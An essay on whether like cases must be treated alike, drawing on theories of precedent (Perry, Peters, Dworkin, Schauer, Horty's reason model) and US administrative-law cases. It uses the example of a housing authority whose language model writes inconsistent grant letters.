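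In practice, it matters more who has to prove that one official is better. Perry would ask Hickey to show only that his case was like Robinson's. The assessor's office would then have to show that Brennan was more likely than Calcutt to be right. It would have struggled, because both men had been eminent barristers and had chaired the Bar, and both had the same information about the murder and the criminal records.

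The robber's case is easier for Perry. Sentences of 10 and 12 years are both correct, so following the earlier decision is worth 1.2 and departing from it is worth 1. Perry would therefore uphold the robber's complaint unless something else counted in favour of 12 years. Marmor thinks fairness isn't a concern as long as the sentence stays within the permissible range. Perry supports the weak principle mainly with examples like the two visa applications, so the dispute depends largely on whether the person refused a visa has a grievance.

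His argument applies better to the authority's model than to any two human officials. The two files contain the same relevant facts, and if the authority has changed nothing since Ana's letter, the model deciding Ben's case has the same abilities as the one that decided hers. Neither decision is then more likely to be right, though a new version of the model might well be better than the old one. An officer who wanted to refuse Ben would need some evidence that was missing when the authority decided Ana's case.

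Courts look for evidence of this kind when they consider overruling themselves. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), an abortion case, the US Supreme Court asked whether the earlier rule had proved unworkable and whether related law or the underlying facts had changed. Perry notes that the earlier court could not have known any of these things. A later court may also have had more time or more judges. By this standard, an authority that decides in March to give savings more weight should be able to point to something it has learned, such as how earlier recipients spent their grants, and not just to a new manager's different opinion.

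Some disagreements, however, persist even with more evidence. The US Supreme Court has a weak presumption in favour of its own constitutional precedents. Barrett argues in *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement* that this presumption sometimes serves less to correct errors than to manage intense disagreements between justices, by keeping the law fairly stable while leaving room for their different views.

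### The case against consistency for its own sake

In *Foolish Consistency*, Peters (1996) denies that likeness is ever a reason in itself. Suppose X fails the bar exam but becomes a lawyer through a clerical error. Y gets the same score, and the examiners correctly turn her down. The maxim that like cases should be treated alike does not help Y, because it implies only that she and X both deserved refusal. To get in, she needs the stronger claim that X's admission is itself a reason to admit her. That claim is close to Perry's moderate principle.

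Peters thinks he can explain why Y seems to have a grievance without accepting that claim. Inconsistent decisions can damage confidence in the examiners and make it harder for people to plan, and they show that somebody received the wrong decision. These are objections to bad effects and to error, not to the difference in treatment itself.

He also argues that the bolder claim is self-defeating. Admitting Y would make her equal to X but unequal to everyone the examiners had correctly refused. Her result would depend on X happening to come first. Following the earlier decision would also let whatever caused the earlier mistake affect the later case. If a judge wrongly allows a lawsuit because he finds the claimant attractive, a later judge who follows that ruling lets the first claimant's looks affect a stranger's case.

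Peters thinks precedent is worth having when it makes the law predictable, protects people who relied on it, saves time or maintains confidence in the courts. But he concludes that courts should openly weigh those benefits against the costs, and should never do an injustice merely to match an earlier one.

Most of this does not count against the weak principle, because that principle never supports repeating an error. Peters also assumes that two like people who are treated differently cannot both have received justice, since the same considerations apply to both. That is true of X and Y but not of the robbers, for whom 10 and 12 years are both just. His argument therefore doesn't address the open cases, which is where Marmor thinks the maxim matters. The accident of order remains a problem, because if the first court had chosen 12 years, Perry's argument would have supported 12 for everyone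 afterwards. But where a range of sentences is acceptable, the first choice within it has to be arbitrary, and following it at least avoids another arbitrary choice in each new case.

Scholars also disagree about whether the wrong in discrimination depends on comparing how people are treated. Peters discusses San Francisco's laundry permits, which the city gave to 79 of 80 white applicants and to no Chinese ones. He says the city was wrong because it used race, an irrelevant characteristic, not because it treated people differently. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, a reply to another scholar, Hellman, grants that a right not to have one's race considered seems at first to need no comparison with anyone else, but it still defends the view that discrimination is a comparative wrong. The comparison does seem to matter here, since a city that refused everyone a permit might be foolish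 but would not be discriminating.

Peters can still object to inconsistent AI on his own theory. He holds that chance is not a relevant reason for treating someone in a particular way, except perhaps when scarce goods are shared out by lottery. If Ana's grant depended on which word the software happened to pick, she was treated unjustly in his sense, even if no one in her position was ever refused. An authority short of money could hold a lottery, but it would have to tell applicants so instead of giving them reasons about savings and children.

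### Dworkin's integrity

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended consistency on different grounds in *Law's Empire* (1986). He imagined a law he called a checkerboard statute. In Peters's version, a country split evenly over abortion allows it for women born in odd-numbered years and forbids it for women born in even-numbered ones. Dworkin expected almost everyone to find such a law offensive, but he did not think justice explained why. Whichever side is right about abortion, the law gives half of the women the right result, which is better than a complete victory for the wrong side. It also gives each side its share of influence.

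Dworkin concluded that another value must be involved, which he called integrity. He compared it to Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from the movements of other planets before anyone had seen it. Integrity requires the state to act on a single coherent set of principles towards everyone. A judge who respects it reads past statutes and decisions as parts of one scheme, works out which principles make the best sense of that scheme, and applies them to the new case. Justice can still outweigh integrity when the two conflict.

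Perry's argument compares decisions, so it gives no reason to object to the letters to Ana and Ben, who both received grants. But the authority acted on one principle towards Ana and on a contradictory one towards Ben, much as the checkerboard statute does with women born in different years. That violates integrity even before Carla applies and the contradiction affects someone's result.

Peters replies that ordinary justice can explain the reaction to checkerboard statutes, if justice covers reasons as well as results. A woman's year of birth has nothing to do with whether she should be able to have an abortion, so the statute treats every woman unjustly, including those who get the right result. On this view too, something may be wrong with Ana's letter or Ben's even though both got the money, but the remedy is different. Peters would tell the authority to find the correct balance between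 a child and savings and correct whichever letter used the wrong one. If the guidance leaves that balance open, there may be no correct answer to find, but integrity still gives the authority a reason to choose one and keep to it.

His other reply is that integrity suits legislatures better than courts. A legislature can rewrite a whole area of law at once, but a judge has to change it one case at a time and should not keep a bad rule just because it matches the others. Different courts are also separate agents. The judge in one case may not know that the next claimant exists, so nobody has chosen between the two claimants on irrelevant grounds. Neither point does much to defend the housing authority, because it sends every letter in its own name and can change its guidance or the model's instructions for all future applicants at once.

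Marmor's reservation about coherence is that one or two earlier decisions are too few to show which way the law is heading, because any two statements that don't contradict each other can fit into some coherent scheme. Ana's and Ben's letters do contradict each other, so those two are enough to show incoherence.

### Contradiction and change of mind

Perry distinguishes inconsistency at one time from inconsistency over time. An official who decides two like cases differently at the same moment normally holds contradictory beliefs, which many philosophers regard as irrational. But a person who believed yesterday that Johannesburg was the capital of South Africa, and has since changed their mind, has done nothing irrational. Perry's argument from fairness concerns decisions made at different times, like Calcutt's and Brennan's.

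Different results do not always contradict each other, even when an official reaches them at the same time. Perry's point assumes that the official thinks the facts call for one particular result. But a judge who sentences two similar robbers to 10 and 12 years on the same afternoon may believe that anything from 8 to 12 years is acceptable. She would contradict herself only if she also said that the crime deserved exactly 10 years and exactly 12.

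The authority's letters contain a contradiction of that sort. The same model wrote both in the same week under the same guidance, with no new information in between. Whether or not a language model has beliefs, the authority sent both statements and cannot stand by both. The fault would be the same if the letters had gone out in the same minute and neither counted as a precedent for the other. The change of policy in March was explained, so it is not a contradiction, though it may disappoint people who relied on the old approach.

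The authority needs a record of when it altered the model, the instructions or the guidance, because the dates on two inconsistent letters do not show whether they contradict each other or reflect a change of policy. A human officer who ranks savings differently in February and in June may have reconsidered in the meantime. If the authority has left a model unchanged, the model has not reconsidered, and two such letters from it contradict each other as much as if it had produced them on the same day.

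## How does a reason given in one case bind the next?

Ana's and Ben's letters contradict each other because the reasons in them apply to more people than Ana and Ben. Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons*, a 1995 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, that nearly all reasons are more general than the decisions they support. "Because he has an eviction notice" explains the grant by placing Ben in a class with everyone else who has one, whereas "because he is Ben" would explain nothing. An official who cites the eviction notice has also taken a position on future applicants who have one.

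Schauer thinks that giving a reason commits the decision-maker to it, partly because people who hear the reason will rely on it. The commitment is provisional, or prima facie, because a later case can contain something that outweighs the reason, and a decision-maker can admit that the reason was a bad one. But someone who gives a reason and then disregards it in a case it plainly covers needs to explain why.

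Schauer accepted that officials need not always give reasons. Juries give none for their verdicts, trial judges often rule on an objection in one word, and the US Supreme Court usually gives no explanation when it declines to hear an appeal. Withholding a reason can be sensible when a decision-maker knows what to do in the present case but cannot foresee the other cases the reason would govern. For example, a judge with one sympathetic claimant in court may have little idea what the next fifty will be like.

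Giving no reasons also has drawbacks. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, observe that judges issue many decisions without detailed reasons, or without any, although lawyers expect writing reasons to make judges deliberate more and keep closer to the law. A housing authority that sent out decisions without reasons would never contradict itself in writing, but Carla would have nothing to compare her case with.

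It is harder to say exactly what a reason commits its author to. The reason in Ben's letter is that the eviction notice outweighs the savings. That can't mean everyone with an eviction notice must get a grant, because Dev had one too and the authority had grounds for refusing him. Theorists disagree about whether a letter like Ben's creates a rule, an example to argue from, or a ranking of one reason above another.

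### Rules, examples and rankings

The law professor Larry Alexander defends the strictest view. On his account, Ben's letter sets a rule that applicants with an eviction notice and savings get a grant, and the authority must apply that rule to everyone it covers or openly overrule it. He argues that no two cases are identical, so if officials may add an exception whenever they find a difference, the rule does not constrain them at all. "Distinguishing" a case, in his view, is overruling part of the rule.

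Rules often cover cases nobody had in mind. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) discusses an example by the legal theorist Lon Fuller, in which a rule forbids sleeping in a railway station and a businessman nods off while waiting for his train. The rule clearly applies to him, yet enforcing it would be ridiculous. Schauer separates hard cases like this, where the words give a clear but apparently wrong answer, from those where the words give no answer. Legislators can at least try to anticipate such cases. A reason written in a letter about one applicant is likely to cover more of them unintentionally. For example, Ben's rule would also apply to an applicant with an eviction notice and £900,000 in the bank.

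Most writers who think of precedents as rules therefore allow later courts to narrow them. The two conditions that Dev's letter met, keeping the old factors and still supporting the old result, come from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who drew on earlier work by A. W. B. Simpson. Simpson saw a paradox in rules that change from case to case, since rules are meant to make decisions consistent.

Edward Levi, who held that judges reason by analogy, accepted the change as normal. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) discusses a decision that suits this view well, *Dillon v. Legg* (1968). A mother had watched a car kill her young daughter. Under the existing "zone of danger" rule, she could recover damages for the shock only if the car had endangered her as well. The California Supreme Court abandoned that rule but declined to replace it. Compensation would depend on whether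 the driver could reasonably have foreseen the emotional injury, and the court gave no definite guidance on what that meant. *Dillon* was still a precedent, and later claimants could argue about how closely their cases resembled it. An overseer could use the same approach with letters, but would need to judge each resemblance separately, and two overseers might well disagree.

The philosophers Grant Lamond and John Horty take a position between these two. On their view, Ben's letter establishes that, in circumstances like his, an eviction notice counts for more than savings. Later officials have to respect that comparison, but they may still refuse someone if the case against a grant includes something that was missing from Ben's. Dev's refusal can therefore be consistent with the decision in Ben's case.

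In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proves that two apparently different accounts of precedent impose the same constraint. An official who refuses Dev can either add an exception to Ana's rule ("unless the applicant has also refused an offer") or leave Ana's reason alone and rank savings plus a refused offer above it. If exceptions may consist only of factors that favor the other side, both methods permit the same decisions. Horty prefers the ranking account, which dissolves Simpson's paradox because the earlier ranking stays fixed and later cases add to it.

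Lamond and Horty differ over how much a decision's wording matters. According to Mullins's *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (2026), Lamond thinks the substance of a decision, not its wording, binds later courts. Horty's model starts from the reason as the court stated it, which makes it less realistic about judges but easier to apply to letters from a language model, since these always contain an explicit reason.

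### The result model and the reason model

Horty sets out two versions of his account, the result model and the reason model. Both represent a decided case by three things, written as c = ⟨X, R, s⟩:

- X is the set of all the factors present in the case.
- s is the outcome, here a grant or a refusal.
- R is the stated reason, a set of factors from X that all favour s.

A case base is a set of such cases. In the reason model, every case produces a ranking of reasons. Let U be any set of factors in the case that favoured the losing side, and let V be any set of factors for the winning side that includes everything in R. Then the case ranks U below V:

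U < V if U ⊆ X⁻ and R ⊆ V

Here X⁻ means the factors in X that count against the outcome, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The stated reason outweighs all the factors against the outcome in that case, and so does any reason that contains it. A case base is inconsistent if it ranks U below V and also V below U. In a new case, a decision made for a given reason is permissible if adding it leaves the case base consistent.

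Under the result model, the reason given in a past case does not affect whether that case binds a new one. A past case decided for one side binds a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for that side, meaning it has every factor for that side that the old case had and no factor against that side that the old case lacked.

Now suppose the authority's case base contains only Ben's grant, and two more people apply. Grace has an eviction notice and savings but no child. Hugo is in the same position as Grace, except that he has turned down an offer of housing.

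Ben's case has the factors f1 (eviction notice), f2 (child) and a1 (savings), and the authority granted his application because of f1. The only factor against him was a1, so his case produces the ranking {a1} < {f1}.

Grace has only f1 and a1. Refusing her because of her savings would produce the ranking {f1} < {a1}, which contradicts the ranking from Ben's case. Savings are the only factor against her, so the authority has no other reason to refuse, and the reason model requires it to give her a grant. Under the result model, the authority could refuse her. Her case is weaker than Ben's because he had a child and she does not, so his grant does not bind the authority.

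Hugo's case has f1 (the eviction notice), a1 (the savings) and a2 (the refused offer). The authority could refuse him because of the savings and the refused offer together, which would produce {f1} < {a1, a2}. This is compatible with {a1} < {f1} from Ben's case, since an eviction notice can outweigh savings alone without outweighing savings and a refused offer together. But if the letter gave only Hugo's savings as the reason, it would again produce {f1} < {a1}, which contradicts the priority from Ben's case.

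| Applicant | Factors | Decision and reason | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | f1, a1 | Refuse because of a1 | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Hugo | f1, a1, a2 | Refuse because of a1 and a2 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Hugo | f1, a1, a2 | Refuse because of a1 | Permissible | Impermissible |

Hugo's two rows have the same facts and the same decision, and only the reason differs. An overseer with a spreadsheet of factors and outcomes could not tell them apart. But if the authority refuses Hugo because of his savings alone, it has given itself a reason to refuse Grace too.

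Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, offer another way to see why Ben's letter protects Grace. They simplify each past case by keeping all the factors against the winner but only those factors in the winner's favour that the stated reason mentions. Simplified this way, Ben's case is about someone with an eviction notice, savings and no child, which is exactly Grace's position. They prove that a case base is consistent if and only if a single decision function could agree with all the simplified cases and never reverse a result because the winning side has more factors in its favour or fewer against it.

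### What the stated reason changes

The fewer factors a reason contains, the more cases it governs. If Ben's letter had cited both his eviction notice and his child, it would have established only {a1} < {f1, f2}, and the authority could have refused Grace. When every letter cites every factor in the winner's favour, the reason model reduces to the result model, which Liu and colleagues therefore treat as a special case. A language model that recites every favourable factor writes letters that look thorough but commit the authority to very little. An overseer who wants testable reasons should ask the model to state which factors would have been enough by themselves.

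A decision that distinguishes an earlier case becomes a precedent itself and adds to the ranking. Dev has all four factors, and the authority refused him because of a1 and a2. His refusal places {f1, f2}, and therefore {f1} alone, below {a1, a2}. Once it is in the case base, the authority no longer has a choice about Hugo and must refuse him. He has the same two factors against him and less in his favour, so a grant would create a contradiction.

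Under the reason model, Ana's letter and Ben's do not conflict. Ana's reason was her child, which gives {a1} < {f2}, and Ben's was the eviction notice, which gives {a1} < {f1}. Both rankings can be true. The contradiction comes from the remark in Ben's letter that a child alone would not outweigh savings. That remark is obiter, meaning it was not needed for the decision, and Horty's definition of a case does not include such remarks. A program that extracted only the deciding reason from each letter would miss the contradiction, so an overseer who wanted to catch it would have to record the remark as a separate ranking, {f2} < {a1}.

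### Factors that come in degrees

In these definitions a factor is either present or absent, so Ella's £400 in savings counts the same as Ana's £4,000. Horty extended the reason model to features that vary in amount, which he calls dimensions, and found that the extended version was equivalent to the result model.

Suppose Ben's notice gives him 14 days to leave, and the next applicant, who is otherwise in the same position, has 15. "Has at least 15 days to find somewhere else" is a reason for refusal, though a weak one, and it did not apply to Ben. The authority therefore did not rank it below anything in Ben's letter, and may rely on it now. If the authority counts children as a quantity, it can use the same argument against Grace, because "has fewer than one child" was not true of Ben. Any respect in which a new applicant's case is weaker than Ben's gives the authority a new reason to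 refuse. Ben's case then binds the authority only when the new applicant's case is at least as strong in every respect, so the reason stated in his letter has no effect of its own.

Horty's *Modifying the reason model* (2020) proposes a change to the definitions that keeps the two models distinct even when features come in degrees. Prakken's *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint* (2021) criticises the versions by Horty and Adam Rigoni and offers an alternative. Horty returns to the subject in the last chapter of his book *The logic of precedent* (2025). The authority could avoid much of the problem by stating thresholds in its letters. If it explained in Ben's letter that a notice of 28 days or less outweighs savings of up to £5,000, one extra day would make no difference to the next applicant. The authority would then be committing itself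 to more than Ben's case required, and would have to be willing to keep that commitment.

Even without degrees, there is a further question of whether having no child should count against Grace. In Mullins's example from trade secret disputes, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, but the absence of a bribe does not help the defendant. Likewise, the guidance counts a child in favour of a grant, but it does not follow that having no child is a reason for refusal. Files can also be incomplete. If Grace left the question about children blank, a model that treated her as having none would be making up a fact as well as a reason. When the authority draws up its list, it has to decide for each factor whether its absence counts for the other side.

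### Case bases that already conflict

The test for a permissible decision assumes that the case base is already consistent. If it contains a contradiction, no new case can make it consistent, so the test would permit no decision. This is a serious gap because real courts contradict one another, and an authority that has sent thousands of letters written by a language model should expect to find contradictions among them.

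Horty suggested a generalisation that requires only that a new decision add no new conflict. Suppose the authority has wrongly refused Grace because of her savings, so that the case base now ranks {a1} below {f1} and {f1} below {a1}. Another applicant in Grace's position could then get either result without adding a conflict. Carla, who has a child and savings but no eviction notice, must still get her grant, because Ana's letter ranks savings below a child and nothing in Grace's refusal contradicts that. The generalisation keeps the rest of the ranking usable, but it doesn't settle who should win where the conflict already exists.

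Other work tries to settle conflicts between precedents by deciding which one prevails. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) begins with two rulings on trade secrets. In both cases, the plaintiff had protected the secret, but competitors could have worked it out by taking the product apart. The first plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, but won. In the second case, the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, which made the plaintiff's case stronger than the first plaintiff's, but the defendant won. A third case that combines all these features is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the first ruling requires the plaintiff to win and the second requires the defendant to win.

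Their solution uses the principle that the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail. Before applying it, a judge discards decisions by courts that have no authority over the present one, and any decisions since overruled. An earlier version, *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024), also sets aside decisions made *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a precedent that should have bound the court. After these exclusions, they work out the conditions under which rank and date are sure to produce a single answer.

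A housing authority has no hierarchy of courts, and if its most recent letter always prevailed, an applicant's result could depend on chance wording in that letter. The authority could create a hierarchy by having senior officers review a sample of decisions and giving those priority over unreviewed ones. It would still need to handle recency carefully. Di Florio and colleagues allow for treating cases decided on the same day or in the same week as simultaneous, since the later court may have had no chance to read the earlier decision. Under that convention, neither Ana's letter nor Ben's would be a precedent for the other.

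### Narrowing the earlier reason

Many lawyers doubt that any of this constrains a skilled writer, who can always find some difference between two cases. Part of the answer is that the difference has to be a factor on a list the authority controls. It also has to bear on the question being decided. If Hugo refused an offer of housing, that may show that he turned down a way out of his difficulties, but it does not show that he can afford a deposit. Some researchers have therefore proposed applying the ranking to each issue separately, so that a factor relevant to one issue can't be used to avoid a precedent on another.

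A writer can also change the earlier reason. To refuse Grace, the authority might explain that Ben got his grant because he had an eviction notice *and* a child. This meets both of Raz's conditions, because the narrower rule keeps the old factor and Ben would still get his grant. It also removes the only ranking that protected Grace. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and thinks it undeniable that appellate courts do it. English law once prevented workers from suing their employer over injuries caused by a fellow employee. The House of Lords got round its earlier decisions by reading them as limited to employees engaged in the same activity. The legal realist Karl Llewellyn described the extreme version, in which a court confines a precedent to its particular facts.

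Mullins proves that if courts can enlarge past reasons without limit, the reason model again collapses into the result model. Courts can expand every past reason, one case at a time, until each includes all the factors on the winning side. Later courts are then bound by the facts and outcomes of earlier cases but not by the reasons the earlier courts wrote.

Horty holds that narrowing a clear reason is simply a form of overruling. Mullins largely agrees but calls it *constrained* overruling. Ordinary overruling removes a case from the case base, whereas narrowing keeps the case's facts and outcome, so narrowing can never introduce a contradiction or permit a result that the result model forbids. Narrowing still differs from distinguishing, because it deletes a ranking that the authority had already announced. The authority does this when it narrows Ben's reason so that it can refuse Grace.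 When it distinguished Ana's case from Dev's, it only added to the ranking and left her reason unchanged. Mullins therefore thinks there are good reasons to let courts narrow precedents only if they can also overrule them.

Related cases can also make a reason harder to narrow. In one of Mullins's examples, a court decides that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry a dog, because it was an assistance animal. That dog was on a leash but had no ticket. A second court rules for another passenger for the same reason, and that dog had its own ticket but no leash. A third passenger's assistance dog has neither. To rule for the airline, a court would have to limit the first decision to dogs on a leash and the second to dogs with a ticket. If it has to narrow related cases in the same way, it cannot do this, because neither feature was present in both cases. Courts therefore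 have fewer ways to narrow a reason as they apply it in more varied circumstances.

Mullins does not make this a strict rule. He thinks a court that narrowed the two decisions on different grounds would break no formal requirement, but would look opportunistic and struggle to justify itself. This deters judges, who sign their opinions and expect other lawyers to criticise them. It is a much weaker deterrent for a language model, which can produce a plausible narrower reading of any letter in seconds and has no professional reputation to lose. The housing authority has little need to let the model narrow earlier letters, because it can announce a change of policy, as it did in March. Grace could then challenge the change instead of arguing about what Ben's letter meant.

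## When do courts treat inconsistency as arbitrary?

A judge must follow or distinguish a binding precedent even if she thinks it was a mistake, but an agency can abandon its earlier approach, as the housing authority did in March. US courts let federal agencies do this but expect them to explain the change. English courts are more reluctant to intervene, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled that unequal treatment is not a separate ground for overturning an official decision.

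### What an American court asks

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Much of the case law on inconsistency comes from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. *The Limits of Intra-Agency Precedent in Arbitrary-and-Capricious Review* (Shrock, 2021) reports over 130 relevant decisions from that court, about three times as many as from the Ninth Circuit. Many of the D.C. Circuit's decisions involve the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates gas and electricity companies and licenses hydroelectric dams.

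When someone complains that an agency treated them worse than others, the court's questions come roughly in this order:

1. Did the agency decide a similar case differently?
2. Does the earlier decision count as a precedent?
3. Did the agency acknowledge the difference?
4. Did it give an adequate reason for it?
5. Did it give that reason at the time, or did its lawyers supply it later?

If no similar case exists, or the earlier decision doesn't count, the agency has nothing to explain. Otherwise, it must have given a reason at the time, and that reason must account for the difference.

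### Finding a similar case

*ANR Storage Co. v. FERC* (2018) shows how close a comparison can be. FERC normally makes natural gas companies charge prices based on their costs, but it lets a company charge market prices if it shows that it lacks market power. ANR Storage had 16% of its market by working gas (the stored gas that customers can draw on) and 15% by how much it could deliver in a day. FERC refused its request to charge market prices, describing the company as a "strong incumbent" that lacked current competitors. Seven years earlier, FERC had approved the same request from DTE Energy, a rival in the same market with shares of 18% and 17%.

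According to Shrock, the court found no fault with FERC's analysis of ANR taken by itself, but held the refusal arbitrary because FERC had not explained why it was stricter with ANR than with DTE, which had larger shares. ANR's case was stronger on those two measures, so even the result model would have required approval unless something else counted against ANR. Being a strong incumbent did not distinguish ANR, because DTE had been one too. In England, by contrast, the court upheld Lord Brennan's deduction from Vincent Hickey's compensation because it was not irrational when taken by itself.

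An agency can usually find some difference between two cases, so courts also ask whether the difference is relevant. In *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Joel Judulang, who had lived in the country since he was eight and faced deportation over an old manslaughter conviction. The Board of Immigration Appeals would consider leniency only if the category of crimes used to deport someone matched a category in the separate rules for turning people away at the border. Judulang's category had no match. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, compared this test to flipping a coin, since the match had no bearing on whether he deserved to stay. The result could also depend on which category an official happened to choose for the charge.

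The government replied that the test was long established and saved money. Kagan answered that flipping coins would also save money, and that long use does not make an arbitrary method less arbitrary. Even if the Board had applied its test identically to everyone, the test would still have separated people by a feature irrelevant to the decision.

### Do unopposed decisions count?

Agencies approve many requests that nobody opposes, and judges disagree about whether those approvals are precedents. *San Diego Gas & Electric Co. v. FERC* (2019) involved a program meant to encourage new investment by letting utilities recover the full cost of certain abandoned projects. FERC refused to cover money that San Diego Gas had already spent, reasoning that this would not encourage new investment, although it had covered such spending for at least two other utilities. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal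 because nobody had protested in the earlier cases, so those cases were not "policy or precedent". Judge Randolph dissented, arguing that the ruling allowed FERC to be inconsistent as long as it avoided explaining itself.

The same question came back a year later. Baltimore Gas and Electric wanted to charge future customers about $38 million for tax-related costs dating back to 2005. FERC refused, saying the company should have asked in its next rate case. The company pointed to four utilities that had received better treatment. FERC's staff had approved three of those requests under delegated authority, and as far as the judges knew, nobody had opposed any of the four. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Williams and Rao (2020) disagreed about whether FERC had to explain the difference at all.

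Judge Rao, writing for the majority on this point, held that it did. FERC could not give its staff authority and then disown how they used it. Third parties' silence did not release FERC from its duty to explain, because it owes that duty to every company it regulates. She thought people are entitled to know what an agency's rules require and to expect reasonably predictable results.

Judge Williams would have counted an earlier decision only if someone had clearly opposed it. Agencies settle many points that nobody contests, and he feared that litigants would search this "past vermicelli", as he called it, for anything loosely similar and make the agency account for it. He read *ANR Storage* as a case about two nearly identical competitors. FERC had argued there that ANR was the greater worry because DTE was already charging market prices, so ANR was losing partly because DTE had applied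 first. Baltimore Gas, by contrast, did not compete with any of the four utilities.

FERC won anyway, because Rao found that it had explained the difference in its original orders. One utility had waited four years to recover its costs and another seven, while Baltimore Gas had waited twelve. The other two utilities had asked for future costs instead of accumulated ones. Shrock points out that courts may treat Rao's view of unopposed decisions as dicta, since the result did not depend on it. He thinks Williams read *San Diego Gas* correctly but that the case was wrongly decided, for the reasons Randolph gave.

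Under Williams's approach, Ana's grant would not help Ben, because nobody opposed it, and the same would be true of almost every grant the housing authority made. Rao's approach suits such a scheme better. The search that worried Williams is also easier with letters about the same four factors than with files from complicated utility cases. His worry is stronger for other factors, because an applicant could search thousands of files for someone who was also recovering from surgery, even though no officer had ever considered whether surgery mattered.

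### Acknowledging a change and explaining it

A court may find an agency's decision arbitrary if the agency ignores its own earlier decisions that point the other way. In *Noranda Alumina, L.L.C. v. Perez*, Prado (2016) describes a mining company, Lone Mountain, that missed the deadline for contesting a safety penalty but had already challenged the citation behind it. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission had said repeatedly that such a challenge was a clear sign that a company meant to contest the penalty as well. Yet the commission refused to reopen Lone Mountain's case without mentioning any of those decisions. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that this was arbitrary because the commission, though free to depart from its earlier decisions, had to address them.

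In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court set out how an agency must justify a change in policy. The Federal Communications Commission had for years tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that a single one could break its rules. The Court upheld the change. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy, that the law permits the new policy, and that there are good reasons for it. The agency must also believe that the new policy is better, though a deliberate change is normally enough to show that. It does not have to convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. It must give a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

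A court would probably accept the authority's March letter, since it states the change and the reasons for it. The authority might owe more to an applicant who had turned down a loan because people in her position had been getting grants.

Rao distinguishes changing a policy from applying an existing one. An agency that applies an existing policy has to show how the new result fits with the earlier ones, as the authority did when it explained how Dev's case differed from Ana's. If a model cites the same guidance in two letters but gives a child different weight in each, it has neither announced a new policy nor identified a difference between the applicants.

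A similar contradiction can occur within one document. *United States Postal Service v. Postal Regulatory Commission* (Edwards, 2015) concerned an order about a cap on postal prices. The Postal Service had tightened its requirements for a discount, so business customers would have to put more detailed barcodes on their mail or pay more. The commission counted this as a price rise because it changed "a basic characteristic of a mailing". In the same order, the commission considered a new requirement to stack certain flat items in bundles of equal height. Customers who did not comply might also pay more, but the commission decided that bundling did not change a basic characteristic and so was not a price rise.

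The commission explained that barcodes required significant changes and bundling only minor ones. Judge Edwards could not see why the size of a change should determine what kind of change it was. The commission had the authority to count such requirements as price rises, and he thought it might well be able to justify treating the two differently. But it had not yet stated a standard that justified the difference, and the Postal Service could not tell how the commission would treat its next requirement.

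### Reasons that arrive too late

In court, the commission's lawyers offered a better argument. They suggested that almost every customer would comply with a trivial requirement, so it might not raise what anyone actually paid. Edwards refused to consider this argument because it was not in the commission's order. It also conflicted with the commission's own rule against relying on forecasts of how customers would behave.

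This restriction comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The Court applied the rule in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after the government dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had found a problem with the belts but had not explained why it was giving up on airbags as well, and the Court would not accept explanations lawyers offered later.

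Without this rule, a duty of consistency would have little effect, because a lawyer who knows which earlier cases the other side has cited can look for a feature that distinguishes them from the present one. A reason the agency gave before the dispute is harder to tailor this way. Unlike a reason invented for one lawsuit, it also helps other people predict how the agency will treat them.

### A late request about a dam

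A divided D.C. Circuit (2026) applied these principles on 24 July 2026, in a dispute about a dam on the Niangua River in Missouri. An electricity cooperative wanted to give up its licence and leave the dam in place. American Whitewater, which represents kayakers and canoeists, wanted the dam removed. It asked to join the proceedings almost nine months after the deadline, saying it had only recently learned of them.

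FERC's rule lists five factors that the agency "may" consider when someone applies late, including whether the applicant had a good excuse, whether letting them in would disrupt the proceedings, and whether anyone else already represented their interests. FERC found that the group had no good excuse and refused its request without considering the other factors. All three judges agreed that the rule allowed this, but they disagreed about whether FERC could do it here after letting in other latecomers without requiring a good excuse.

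The table lists some of the requests the judges discussed, with Judge Pan's reasons for distinguishing them from American Whitewater's. She dissented on this point.

| Proceeding | Delay | FERC's decision | Pan's ground for distinguishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Whitewater's request | Almost 9 months | Refused | |
| Athens Utilities Board (2021) | 2 weeks | Allowed | Short delay at an early stage |
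| West Texas LPG Pipeline (2018) | A few days | Allowed | Short delay, and a hurricane had affected staff |
| Northern Natural Gas (2021) | 7 months | Allowed | FERC announced an unexpected policy change after the deadline |
| Transcontinental Gas (2023) | Over 14 and 19 months | Allowed | A small volunteer group had no lawyers |
| Mountain Valley Pipeline (2017) | Over 19 months | Allowed | It came before FERC adopted a stricter policy in 2018 |

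Someone comparing only facts and outcomes might agree with Pan that none of these cases matches American Whitewater's. The group was experienced, and its only excuse was that it had missed the two notices FERC published. Pan thought that a party complaining of unequal treatment must show why the differences between the cases do not matter, and that the group had not done so.

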